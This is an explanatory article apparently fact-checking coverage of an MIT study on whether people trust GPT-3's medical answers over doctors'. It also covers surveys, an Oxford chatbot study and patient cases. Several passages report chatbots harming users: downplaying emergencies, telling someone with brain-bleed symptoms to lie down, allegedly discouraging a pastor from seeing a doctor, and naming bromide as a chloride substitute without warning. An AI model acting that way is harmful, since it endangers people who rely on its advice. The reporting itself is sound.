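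The non-experts became more accurate overall with AI, largely because they deferred to it, which helps when the AI is right but can mislead them when it is wrong. They trusted the language model's explanations whether these were right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. The clinicians were better at catching the AI's mistakes, and did best when they saw only its prediction. The participants were not choosing between an AI and a doctor, so this study doesn't support the January headlines either.

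Other experiments suggest that people can sometimes tell inaccurate medical advice from accurate advice. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, participants rated their trust in inaccurate advice about two points lower than their trust in accurate advice, after adjusting for age, gender, chatbot use and health literacy. The difference between high- and low-accuracy answers in the MIT study was a tenth of that size, although the two studies' ratings are not directly comparable. The errors may have been easier to spot in one study than in the other.

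In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026), 405 participants each judged both true and false health information, presented as a chatbot's answer, an online news article or a forum discussion. They could generally tell true from false, but they found false information more credible as a chatbot's answer or a forum discussion than as a news article. If a forum has the same effect as a chatbot, the problem is not limited to AI, and a headline that attributes it to people's faith in machines is incomplete.

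The preference for AI-written text can also be very small. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found that participants gave health information from a language model an average trust score of 3.97, against 3.89 for information from human professionals. The effect of the source was statistically significant, but the gap was only 0.08 points. The researchers cautioned that trust does not imply accuracy. Their result makes it more plausible that AI's small lead in the MIT study was real, but it does not show that people prefer AI text that contains errors.

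### How good the doctors' answers were

The MIT team sorted only the AI answers by accuracy, so a headline writer who contrasts AI's errors with doctors' correct answers is assuming that the doctors were right. The one-sided sorting also made both comparisons uneven. AI had an advantage in the high-accuracy group, which contained only AI answers that had passed a check by four physicians, because the doctors' answers had not been screened this way. Doctors had the advantage in the low-accuracy group, because participants compared the AI's weaker answers with an ordinary mixture of doctors' answers. Strikingly, the weaker AI answers still did as well as the doctors'. This could mean that readers are poor judges of medicine, that the doctors' answers were poorly written, or both.

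There is good evidence that the writing mattered. Participants rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97, compared with 4.48 for low-accuracy and 4.58 for high-accuracy AI answers. This is the only question in the table on which low-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than doctors' answers. The 98 people in the first experiment, which used the same set of answers, also found both kinds of AI answer significantly easier to understand.

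A question from an American football player shows the difficulty readers faced. He was an offensive lineman, a position that involves a lot of blocking with the hands, and he asked how to tape his hands and fingers to prevent injury.

The doctor gave useful advice. The player could tape a single joint or "buddy tape" a finger to the one beside it. When buddy taping, he should avoid the joints and put light padding between the fingers; on a single finger, he should tape in a figure of eight. He should not make the tape too tight or let it roll up, because a rolled edge can form a ring that tightens as he moves and cuts off circulation. A trainer should apply the tape if possible, and a swollen, injured finger needs medical attention rather than tape.

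But the doctor packed all this into a few long, tangled sentences, with an unclosed bracket and typos such as "gt" and "circulaiton". In the first sentence, the doctor mentions two ways of applying tape but breaks off to warn about tightness before describing either.

GPT-3's answer was to tape the fingers together so that they could not move independently, which would help stop them bending the wrong way or catching on something, and to tape the palms to prevent bruising. The answer is tidy and easy to follow, but it leaves out tightness, circulation, padding and what to do about an injured finger.

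GPT-3's answer is clearer, but a reader who knew about taping would probably prefer the doctor's because its warnings could prevent harm. Other readers can spot the typing errors but not GPT-3's omissions, so they may rate the less complete answer as more complete. The preprint does not give participants' ratings for this question, so the example only illustrates how the averages might have come about.

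Other doctors' replies had different faults. A patient with constant headaches after a brain injury asked how to get a diagnosis of occipital neuralgia, a kind of nerve pain at the back of the head. The doctor repeated almost the whole question before advising the patient to see a primary care doctor or a neurologist. Another patient asked whether medical marijuana would interact with two blood pressure drugs and a pacemaker. The doctor first corrected the patient's description of how pacemakers work, then said that no clinical trials had addressed the drug question. GPT-3 also answered that research was limited, but it did not correct the patient, and it told them to consult a healthcare provider.

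Shekar and colleagues compared the answers' length, emotional tone and readability to check whether language could explain their results. They found no significant differences and concluded that they had controlled for such factors. That conclusion is too strong, because their readability measure, the Flesch Reading Ease score, depends on the length of sentences and the number of syllables in words. Misspelled words and sentences that change direction halfway through hardly affect the score. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the answers are better evidence, and these differed sharply.

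But clarity cannot be the whole explanation. Low-accuracy AI answers were about half a point easier to understand than doctors' answers, but their lead in trust was less than half that size and not statistically significant. For a fairer test, researchers could have an editor correct the doctors' answers, or add the same typing errors to the AI answers, and see whether the ratings changed.

### What physicians thought of the same answers

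The later evaluation by physicians gives a better idea of how accurate the doctors' answers were. Six physicians, in two groups of three, evaluated answers without knowing whether a doctor or AI had written them. One group read doctors' answers to 75 of the questions and AI answers to the other 75, and the other group read the reverse, so none of the six saw both answers to the same question. Three of the original four physicians provided the scores for which the source was known.

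The researchers added each answer's three ratings to get a score from 3 to 9. "Strength" in the table means how definite an answer's claims were.

| Average score | Doctors, source hidden | AI, source hidden | Doctors, source known | AI, source known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.24 | 8.11 | 8.12 | 7.00 |
| Strength | 7.73 | 7.65 | 7.60 | 7.13 |
| Completeness | 7.43 | 7.23 | 7.29 | 6.29 |

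Physicians who did not know the source rated the doctors' answers good but not perfect, with an average of 8.24. The answers would get that average if three in every four received one "maybe" and no other criticism. The same physicians rated the AI answers almost as accurate, and the difference was not significant (P = 0.2258). With 150 answers of each kind, the true difference plausibly lies between about a third of a point in the doctors' favor and a tenth of a point in the AI's, so the doctors' answers may be slightly more accurate but are unlikely to be much more accurate.

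Physicians who knew the source gave AI answers significantly lower scores on all three measures. Their accuracy scores for the AI answers were 1.11 points lower than in the blind evaluation, while their scores for the doctors' answers were only 0.12 lower. If they had been stricter overall, both scores should have fallen by about the same amount. Shekar and colleagues therefore conclude that the physicians were biased against AI.

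Bias is a reasonable explanation, but there are others. Different people rated the answers in the two conditions, so the scores might have differed even without the label. The original physicians also rated the AI answers first and returned later to rate the doctors' answers, when their standards might have changed. And physicians may check a text more carefully when they know it comes from an AI, so some of the lost points could reflect real mistakes missed by the physicians who didn't know the source.

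A more recent study did not find the same effect. According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty in a randomized study rated AI consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. The study suggests that physicians do not always rate AI advice lower, but it does not settle whether the MIT team's explanation was right for short answers to patients, because the advice in this study was written for doctors.

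The blind scores also cast doubt on the word "errors". The physicians whose ratings put 66 of the 150 AI answers in the low-accuracy group knew that an AI had written them. With three ratings per answer, the team's cutoff for low accuracy was a score of 6 or below, slightly more lenient than its cutoff for four ratings. The blind scores for AI averaged 8.11, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.96. However the scores were distributed, that average and spread mean that at most about 26 of the 150 answers can have scored 6 or below. So at least 40 of the 66 low-accuracy answers would have counted as high-accuracy if the researchers had used the blind scores.

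Participants who rated low-accuracy AI answers about the same as doctors' answers may not have been as gullible as the coverage implied. Physicians who also didn't know the source of the answers found no significant difference in accuracy between AI and doctors. Still, GPT-3's suggestion that lung surgery might help with air trapped under the skin was misleading, and a physician who doesn't know the source can also miss a mistake when reading quickly.

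### Where the abstract goes beyond the results

Some of the misreporting began with the paper's abstract, which MIT Media Lab reproduces on its website. It states that both experts and nonexperts showed bias, "finding AI-generated responses to be more thorough and accurate than doctors' responses". Hedrih repeated the claim for PsyPost, and a journalist who read only the abstract would have had no reason to doubt it.

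The physicians' scores do not support the bias described in the abstract. On average, physicians rated doctors' answers higher for accuracy and completeness, whether or not they knew the source. The differences were large when they knew the source but not significant when they didn't. In the preprint's discussion section, the authors describe the physicians as more critical of answers labeled as AI-generated, which is the opposite of what the abstract says.

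The abstract also contains a similar but correct statement, that experts rated AI answers significantly higher when they did not know the source. This compares ratings of the same AI answers under two conditions (8.11 against 7.00 for accuracy), not AI answers with doctors' answers. The authors may have conflated the two comparisons when they summarized their results.

The claim may have attracted little attention because experts have preferred AI answers in other research. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that evaluators in many studies judged AI answers more complete, informative or helpful than physicians', especially for general questions. Physicians matched or beat AI in some specialized areas, such as questions about autism. The studies generally found no major harmful errors, only occasional inaccuracies.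 The review makes the abstract's claim plausible for AI in general, but the MIT team's physicians did not provide evidence for it.

The abstract also states that participants showed "a high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice" in low-accuracy answers. This claim is based on their average rating of 3.85 for following the advice, a little below "agree" on the scale. Participants gave these ratings while imagining that they had asked their own doctor someone else's question.

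"Potentially harmful" is an assumption, because the physicians in the MIT study did not rate danger. The MIT team could have asked them to, but without those ratings it could check only whether people trusted answers that physicians considered less accurate. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) collected ratings of potential harm for AI answers to 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians rated each answer for harm, accuracy and completeness, and ten people without medical training rated the same answers for trustworthiness. Researchers can use these ratings to check whether people trust answers that physicians consider dangerous.

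The claim is even harder to interpret because the advice in an answer is often to see a doctor. Someone who agreed to follow GPT-3's reply about marijuana and heart medicines would be agreeing to consult a healthcare provider, which is sensible even if a physician doubted the rest of the answer.

The same problem affects the abstract's statement that participants would "incorrectly seek unnecessary medical attention". Their average rating for seeking medical attention was 3.66 after low-accuracy AI answers and 3.42 after doctors' answers, and the three types of answer did not differ significantly. The researchers also did not establish which patients needed care. The patient with headaches after a brain injury probably did, since the doctor advised getting an evaluation soon. A participant who agreed to seek medical attention after reading that advice was following it, but would have given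 the same response on the questionnaire as someone who was worrying needlessly.

A higher score for seeking medical attention is not necessarily a bad sign, because too little medical attention can be more dangerous than too much. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, by Yarza Navarro-Schär, describes a Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI. He alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly called his symptoms harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor, while people around him urged him to go to the hospital. According to his account, he entered intensive care in July 2025 with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blocked lung artery.

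One heading in the preprint's discussion section contains a similar overstatement, describing low-accuracy answers as "deemed more trustworthy", though the text below it acknowledges that the difference was not significant. A reader who skimmed the headings would get the same message as from the January headlines.

The stronger version has since appeared in a research paper. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring that trust, cites a "recent MIT study" as finding that patients often trust AI recommendations more than those of human clinicians, "even when the AI advice is demonstrably incorrect". It adds that participants were less likely to challenge AI guidance and more inclined to follow it with confidence. In their second experiment, the MIT researchers found no significant difference in participants'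 willingness to follow the advice or in their wish to look for more information, and they did not ask how confidently participants would follow it.

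## Could people tell AI answers from doctors', and did knowing the source matter?

Participants in the MIT study could not tell GPT-3's answers from doctors', but they tended to trust an answer more when it was labeled as a doctor's. The study therefore does not support the broadest version of the headline, that people trust AI over doctors. Most surveys and experiments by other researchers also suggest that people trust doctors more, although they show that many people act on AI advice without seeing a doctor.

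### Liking an answer and trusting its source

In the MIT study's second experiment, participants rated accurate AI answers above doctors' answers, but they did not know that an AI had written them. Someone who would never ask a chatbot about their health could have read GPT-3's reply about taping fingers, assumed that a doctor wrote it and called it trustworthy. That rating would have raised the AI's average even though the reader trusted doctors rather than AI.

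To find out whether people trust AI as a source, researchers have to tell them the source. The cleanest method is to give everyone the same text but tell one group that a doctor wrote it and another that an AI did. Any difference between the groups' ratings, beyond what chance would explain, comes from the label.

People who open ChatGPT know they are reading an AI's answer, but a patient who gets a message from a hospital may not know if AI wrote it. Shekar and colleagues mention that UC San Diego Health, UW Health and Stanford Health Care were among the first to use AI to answer patients' messages. The ratings of unlabeled answers are more relevant to these messages, but the headlines were about people who knowingly choose AI.

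### Guessing who wrote the answers

In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They correctly identified the source of 50 percent of the doctors' answers, 53 percent of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50 percent of the low-accuracy ones. The differences were not statistically significant (P = 0.65). With roughly 300 guesses for each type of answer, chance could easily move any of these figures by five percentage points.

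Participants attributed about half the answers of each type to a doctor and half to an AI, so their guesses had almost nothing to do with the actual source. Some of the doctors' replies contained typing errors that might have suggested a human author, but average accuracy was still no better than chance.

Participants were nevertheless fairly confident in their guesses. Their average confidence ranged from 3.77 to 4.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, and it did not differ significantly between right and wrong guesses. The highest average was for low-accuracy AI answers that they had mistaken for a doctor's, but the difference was too small to mean much.

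The test was hard because participants saw one short answer at a time and had to pick a source even if they had no idea. They might have done better if they had seen a doctor's answer and an AI's side by side, or had a longer exchange. The result is also specific to GPT-3's style of writing, and people who have since used chatbots regularly may recognize AI answers more easily.

The second experiment used the same collection of answers with different participants. If these participants were no better at spotting AI answers than those in the first experiment, a preference for AI as a source cannot explain their higher ratings for accurate AI answers.

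### The same answers under different labels

In the third experiment, 100 people each saw one of three labels ("doctor", "AI" or "doctor assisted by AI") at the start of the survey. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so some participants read doctors' answers credited to AI, and others read GPT-3's answers credited to a doctor.

The label made no significant difference to most of the ratings, including whether participants thought an answer was valid or would follow its advice, but it did affect trust. The table shows the average trust ratings from the preprint.

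| Who really wrote the answer | Labeled "doctor" | Labeled "AI" | Labeled "doctor assisted by AI" | P, all three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 | 0.022 |
| AI, high accuracy | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 | 0.004 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 | 0.49 |

Participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers significantly more when they were labeled "doctor" than when they were labeled "AI" (P = 0.013) or "doctor assisted by AI" (P = 0.01). They also trusted doctors' answers more when they were labeled "doctor" than "doctor assisted by AI" (P = 0.021), but the difference between the "doctor" and "AI" labels was not significant (P = 0.20). The label had no significant effect on trust in low-accuracy AI answers.

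All three types of answer had their highest average trust when they were labeled as coming from a doctor. This runs against the headline, because if people trusted AI over doctors, they should have trusted the same answer more when they believed it came from AI.

The study comes closest to the headline's comparison with the answers whose labels happened to be correct. Doctors' answers labeled "doctor" averaged 4.15 for trust, while AI answers labeled "AI" averaged 4.10 if they were accurate and 3.93 if they were not. The researchers did not report a test of these differences, and only about a third of the 100 participants saw each label, so the doctors' small lead could easily be due to chance. But accurate AI answers no longer had the clear 0.41-point advantage they had in the second experiment.

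The "AI" label did not raise participants' trust, but those who saw it still rated answers about 4 on average, meaning they agreed that the answers were trustworthy. Under every label, participants on average trusted high-accuracy AI answers more than doctors' answers.

Shekar and colleagues suggest that a trusted source and a good answer reinforce each other, since the "doctor" label helped accurate AI answers but not inaccurate ones. The evidence for this is weak. Compared with the "AI" label, the "doctor" label added 0.45 points to accurate answers and 0.16 points to inaccurate ones, but the preprint reports no test of whether those two effects differ.

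The label effect could also be a fluke. The researchers ran 24 tests of the labels, covering eight questions for each of three types of answer. If labels had no effect, chance alone would produce about one P value below 0.05 on average. The study found two, both for questions about trust.

However, the study's design may have hidden some of the labels' influence. Participants saw the label at the start and could have forgotten it by the tenth answer. The questionnaire also still told them to imagine asking their own doctor, which conflicted with the "AI" label. That makes the lack of a difference in willingness to follow the advice hard to interpret.

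The "doctor assisted by AI" label did poorly, which the authors acknowledge is awkward for the paper's recommendation to involve medical professionals. A doctor's supervision could still make the advice safer but may not make patients trust it more, at least when their only explanation is a four-word label.

### Experiments by other researchers

Larger experiments have found a similar preference for human sources. Reis and colleagues at the University of Würzburg in Germany published one in Nature Medicine in 2024, before the MIT paper appeared. They compared reactions to a physician, an AI chatbot and a physician working with AI, and found that people were suspicious of medical advice that involved AI.

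Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested the effect of source labels on 1,502 American adults in July 2025, telling each that advice came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Participants read three conversations, about eating eggs with high cholesterol, going to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and freezing eggs to preserve fertility. The researchers dropped anyone who could not name the source afterward, so forgotten labels were less of a problem than in the MIT experiment.

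For the cholesterol and chest discomfort conversations, participants rated the human nurse's advice as significantly more credible (3.53 out of 5) than the AI nurse's (3.13) or ChatGPT's (3.21). The gap is about as large as the one the MIT team found for accurate AI answers, and is based on 15 times as many people. Participants were also slightly more inclined to say that the patient should take the human nurse's advice (3.36 out of 4, against 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT).

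The researchers also varied whether the advice matched common expectations. Some participants read that a patient with chest discomfort should seek emergency care at once, while others read that the patient probably had acid reflux, which was accurate in the case described but less expected. Participants rated expected advice at 3.46 and unexpected advice at 3.12, a difference nearly as large as the one between human and AI sources. For someone without medical training, how sensible an answer sounds may therefore matter about as much as who gives it. This fits the MIT result that participants judged most of the low-accuracy answers valid.

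People who agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do" tended to see the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less trustworthy and fair. Both correlations were weak (0.18 and -0.13 on a scale from -1 to 1), and ChatGPT did not benefit in the same way. The headline may be true of some people who already distrust doctors, but Landrum and colleagues studied nurses, and most people may see doctors differently.

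### What people say about doctors and AI

Survey respondents know which sources they are being asked about, so surveys bear more directly on the headline's claim than ratings of anonymous text do. They need careful reading, because some measure which sources people use and others measure which they trust.

Gallup's *Four Ways Americans Seek Medical Advice* reports that 73 percent of American adults surveyed from 20 to 26 November 2025 said they turn to doctors or other professionals at a practice they visit regularly. Sixteen percent said they use AI, the same share as use social media and slightly fewer than use books.

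Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* surveyed 5,111 adults a month earlier and also asked about accuracy. Among people who got health information from professionals, 65 percent called it extremely or very accurate. The figure for chatbots was 18 percent, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication. Nearly half rated chatbots very convenient, and more than 40 percent said the information was easy to understand.

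The health research organization KFF found a similar difference in use in late February 2026, as PBS reported. These surveys are summarized below.

| Survey | What respondents said | Doctors or other professionals | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | They get health information from this source at least sometimes | 85% | 22% |
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | The information they get from it is extremely or very accurate | 65% | 18% |
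| Gallup, November 2025 | They turn to it for medical information or advice | 73% | 16% |
| KFF, February 2026 | They sought health information from it in the past year | About 80% | About 30% |

The usage figures are weak evidence about trust, because people also need doctors for prescriptions, tests and operations. The question about accuracy is better evidence. If anything, it probably overstates how accurate people think chatbots are, since people who think a source is useless are less likely to use it, and so less likely to be asked to rate it.

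*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a late-2025 survey of more than 5,500 adults. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 33 percent trusted it, 34 percent distrusted it and the rest did neither. Only 4 percent strongly trusted its accuracy.

More recent surveys show some openness to AI, mostly under human supervision. In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 American adults, more than half were open to AI analyzing scans and lab results if a professional supervised it, but they were wary of letting it drive diagnoses, according to CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* (2026). Becker's Physician Leadership's *Patients want a say over AI in their care* reports that 72 percent also considered it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them when AI was involved,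 and 81 percent did when it was used to make a diagnosis. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, describes a survey in which patients were more comfortable than doctors with AI in care decisions, as long as humans kept oversight.

### Evidence in the headline's favor

The strongest support comes from Russia. The headline of Sostav's *60% пользователей доверяют советам чат-ботов больше, чем врачам* (2026) translates as "60% of users trust chatbots' advice more than doctors", which is almost exactly the claim in the January coverage. But the article's own summary says that one person in two is ready to put AI's advice above a doctor's opinion, which is weaker than already doing so. The 60 percent also refers to users rather than the whole population. Sostav covers advertising and marketing, and its figure is very different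 from those in the American surveys. This may reflect a real difference between countries or in how the question was asked.

An American survey from the same month had a similar headline but a much weaker result. Talker News' *Trust robots over doctors?* (2026) reports that one in seven Americans trust AI chatbots as much as a doctor. That figure can't confirm the headline's claim that many AI users already trust "robots" over doctors, because it measures equal trust and covers Americans in general, not just AI users.

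People's behavior gives more reason for concern than their stated trust. Raynes and Maese found that 14 percent of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider in the past 30 days because of AI's information or advice. In a KFF poll published in March 2026, about 42 percent of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. Of the people who answered a Pew Research Center (2026) question about what they used chatbots for, 29 percent said they used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

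People who don't follow up with a doctor don't always prefer AI. Someone who asks about a mild cold may not need a doctor, and others can't get one. Among recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32 percent told Raynes and Maese that they had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2 percent in households earning $180,000 or more. Overall, 21 percent of recent users had used AI because a provider had made them feel dismissed or ignored, which is closer to the loss of trust in doctors that the headline implies.

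### Whether trust in AI is increasing

NewsBytes wrote in August 2025 that people increasingly trust AI's medical advice. The MIT study can't show such a rise, because the researchers measured each group of participants only once. They would have had to ask comparable people the same questions at least twice to detect one. The wording may come from the paper's abstract, which contains the phrase "increased trust" in reference to inaccurate AI advice. A reader could easily take that to mean a change over time.

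The separate surveys above also can't be combined into a trend in Americans' use of AI for health information, because their questions differed. Gallup asked which sources people turn to (16 percent said AI), Pew asked what they use at least sometimes (22 percent), and KFF asked about the past year (about 30 percent).

Repeated surveys suggest that use and approval have moved in opposite directions. In November 2025, Burke-Garcia of NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, reported in *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* that about a quarter of American adults had used AI for health information. NORC's follow-up, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, found that use had risen most among people aged 45 and older and among first-time users. Trust was slightly higher among people without regular access to care.

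In the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center's 2026 survey of 1,007 adults, 42 percent were open to AI as part of their health care, down from 52 percent in 2024, according to Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026). The share who believed AI could make health care more efficient fell from 64 to 55 percent. Yet 51 percent said they had used AI to help make important health decisions without consulting a professional.

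When asked about openness to AI "as part of their health care", these people may have pictured a hospital using it on them, while the question about decisions concerns a tool they chose to use themselves. Someone could reasonably object to a hospital using AI on them and still consult it on their own.

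## The model, the date, the journal and the patient cases in the reports

News reports obscured the MIT study's date and which model it tested, and sometimes named the wrong journal. This made the study look more current and authoritative than it was. NewsBytes also included two patient cases unrelated to the study. Misreporting the model matters most, because readers will apply results from a program that is no longer available to the chatbot on their phone.

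### From text-davinci-002 to "an AI model like ChatGPT"

NewsBytes wrote in January that the study used "an AI model like ChatGPT". The model, text-davinci-002, resembles ChatGPT in that both are large language models made by OpenAI. But OpenAI released it in 2022, months before ChatGPT, and withdrew it in January 2024, so people who read about the study in 2026 could not have tried it.

The MIT team capped each answer at 256 tokens, or about 190 English words. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a longer one. The cap made little difference because the AI answers averaged 40 to 44 words, so nearly all of them must have ended well below the limit. Chatbots today typically write answers several times as long, which leaves more room for warnings and mistakes.

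Readers who picture ChatGPT will unfairly apply the physicians' low opinion of many GPT-3 answers to ChatGPT, a newer program. They may also assume that people find ChatGPT's mistakes just as convincing as GPT-3's, but the study has no data on that.

### Whether the results carry over to newer models

Shekar and colleagues expect newer models to keep producing false statements because they are built like GPT-3. They also expect people without medical training to still have trouble telling AI answers from doctors', and think such problems could grow as the models improve.

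As predicted, newer models still give bad medical answers, at rates that depend heavily on the questions and on what counts as bad. The prediction about readers is still unconfirmed.

Of GPT-3's answers, 44 percent were low-accuracy, and participants judged 87 percent of such answers valid. If they had read all of GPT-3's answers, they would have accepted about 38 low-accuracy answers in every 100. If a newer model gave low-accuracy answers only 10 percent of the time and readers were no better at noticing them, the figure would fall to about 9 in 100. Better accuracy would therefore prevent most of the damage even if readers' judgment didn't improve, but anyone who got a low-accuracy answer would be just as likely to accept it as before.

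The 87 percent could also change. People who have used chatbots for years may have learned some caution. But a better model makes fewer obvious mistakes, and the ones that remain may be harder to see. Girish Nadkarni, a doctor and AI researcher at Mount Sinai in New York, took part in a study that gave chatbots a range of medical scenarios. "When there was a textbook medical emergency, ChatGPT got it right," he said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). But in 52 percent of the emergency cases, the chatbots treated the problem as less serious than it was. In one example, a patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and their breathing was about to fail, but the chatbot did not send them to the emergency department. Most people would recognize a textbook emergency without help, and they need advice most in the less obvious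 cases, where they are also least able to check it.

Newer chatbots can also go wrong in ways that the MIT experiments would not have detected. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* describes research in which popular chatbots often failed to recognize false health claims written in confident, medical-sounding language. The patients on HealthTap mostly asked plain questions in their own words, which doesn't test how a chatbot handles false but impressive-sounding text pasted from a wellness site.

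Experiments with later systems best support the authors' prediction. In one of them, the study of skin images that Zewe reported, non-experts deferred to AI even when it was wrong. It is therefore reasonable to expect people to believe many of a newer model's mistakes.

### A test with real conversations

On 9 February 2026, about two weeks after the January coverage, Andrew Bean, Luc Rocher and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a study in Nature Medicine in which participants talked to chatbots themselves. The researchers gave about 1,300 British adults a description of a medical problem and asked them what the condition might be and what to do about it. Some participants consulted one of three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, often an online search.

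After talking to the chatbots, participants correctly identified the condition only about a third of the time, according to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Only 43 percent chose the right next step, such as whether to go to the emergency room or stay home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time.

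Most of that knowledge did not reach users in the conversation. They left out important details, and when a chatbot offered several possible conditions, they often settled on a wrong one. Bean told OPB that chatbots do well in controlled situations, but people use them in a far messier way.

The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. One was "told to lie down in a dark room", according to the researchers, quoted in *Chatbots provided incorrect, conflicting medical advice, researchers found*. The other was correctly advised to seek emergency care.

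The MIT experiments included no conversations, so they could not have uncovered any of this. The Oxford results also complicate the idea of "overtrust". The MIT authors worry about people who believe a wrong answer, but some Oxford participants received the right answer and didn't use it. A campaign to make the public more skeptical of chatbots might help the first group but not the second, or even make the second group's problem worse.

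Rocher wrote in a post announcing the results that people "are better off using online searches or their own judgment" (reproduced by the political blog Crooks and Liars, 2026). The paper's summary makes the milder claim that people with chatbots did no better than the control group. Neither version compares chatbots with doctors, so this study can't confirm or refute the January headlines.

OpenAI responded that current versions of ChatGPT are significantly better at health questions than the one in the study, which the company has phased out. It said its internal data showed that newer models were far less likely to make common mistakes, including in potentially urgent situations. This objection is strong against the MIT study but weaker here, because the models could already recognize nearly all the conditions and more medical knowledge would have helped little. To do better, a newer chatbot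 would have to be better at getting information from people, for instance by asking whether a headache had come on suddenly. It might well be, but error rates measured without a human user would not show it.

### The date and the journal

The January coverage presented the study as recent, though the paper was eight months old. The research itself was much older, since the model dated from 2022 and the authors had submitted the manuscript in June 2023.

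The participants' experience is out of date as well. ChatGPT had been public for about seven months when the journal received the manuscript, so few of the participants can have had much practice with chatbots. Surveys suggest that people's use of AI and their opinion of it have both changed since then. The study's findings date from the first months of the technology's popularity and may not reflect how people respond to AI advice in 2026.

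The study was covered repeatedly between August 2025 and January 2026, so someone who came across three or four of the articles could easily believe that several groups of scientists had independently reached the same conclusion.

*Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors* makes a smaller mistake, dating the paper to June 2025 when it appeared in May. The journal may have assigned it to a June issue after publishing it online, and in any case a month's difference does not affect what anyone would conclude from the study.

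The same sentence wrongly placed the paper in the New England Journal of Medicine. The paper appeared in NEJM AI, which was less than 18 months old at the time. The New England Journal of Medicine is famous for large clinical trials that change how doctors treat patients, so readers will probably assume that the evidence is of that kind. The mistake does not alter the results, but it makes them seem weightier and sends readers who want to check them to the wrong website.

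The mistake was avoidable. Digital Health Insights gave the correct journal and month in November, and the citation on the MIT Media Lab website names NEJM AI. The paper's identifier in that citation, AIoa2300015, is also a clue to the study's age, since "23" appears to stand for the year of submission.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

NewsBytes illustrated the dangers of AI advice with the case of a man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide. His doctors described the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk. The report appeared in Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases on 5 August 2025, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. Live Science's later article, *Diagnostic dilemma*, cites the report with the year 2026, which makes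 this case, too, look newer than it is.

The patient was 60 and had no history of psychiatric illness. He came to the emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water that staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, so the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood test seemed to show too much chloride because it also reacts to bromide. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in the hospital.

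Once he was better, he said he had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to try removing the chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

Vice reported that the man wanted to reduce salt and that ChatGPT told him to replace it with sodium bromide. Both details differ from the medical report, which says he wanted to eliminate chloride and had read in ChatGPT that bromide can take its place, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". ChatGPT may therefore have given him an answer about chemistry or cleaning, which he applied to his diet, rather than advice to eat a poisonous substance.

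The doctors did not have the patient's conversation with ChatGPT and say they will never know exactly what it wrote. From the dates, they think he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It mentioned that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. The doctors presume that a medical professional would have asked, which is their most useful criticism of the chatbot. In the Oxford study, too, much depended on information that users had not supplied.

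When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson cited the company's terms, under which its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI also says more than 40 million people consult ChatGPT for health information every day, so the terms evidently do little to discourage this use.

### The man who tied off a growth

The second patient in the NewsBytes article was a Moroccan man whom a chatbot had supposedly told to use rubber bands on a hemorrhoid. According to Vice, however, the man asked ChatGPT about a cauliflower-like growth near his anus, and the chatbot mentioned hemorrhoids and suggested elastic ligation. He tried to do this himself with a thread and ended up in agony in the hospital, where doctors removed the growth, a genital wart three centimeters across.

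Vice names a medical journal for the bromide case but not for this one, so the details are second-hand and less certain. If these details are right, NewsBytes is wrong about both the thread and the hemorrhoid.

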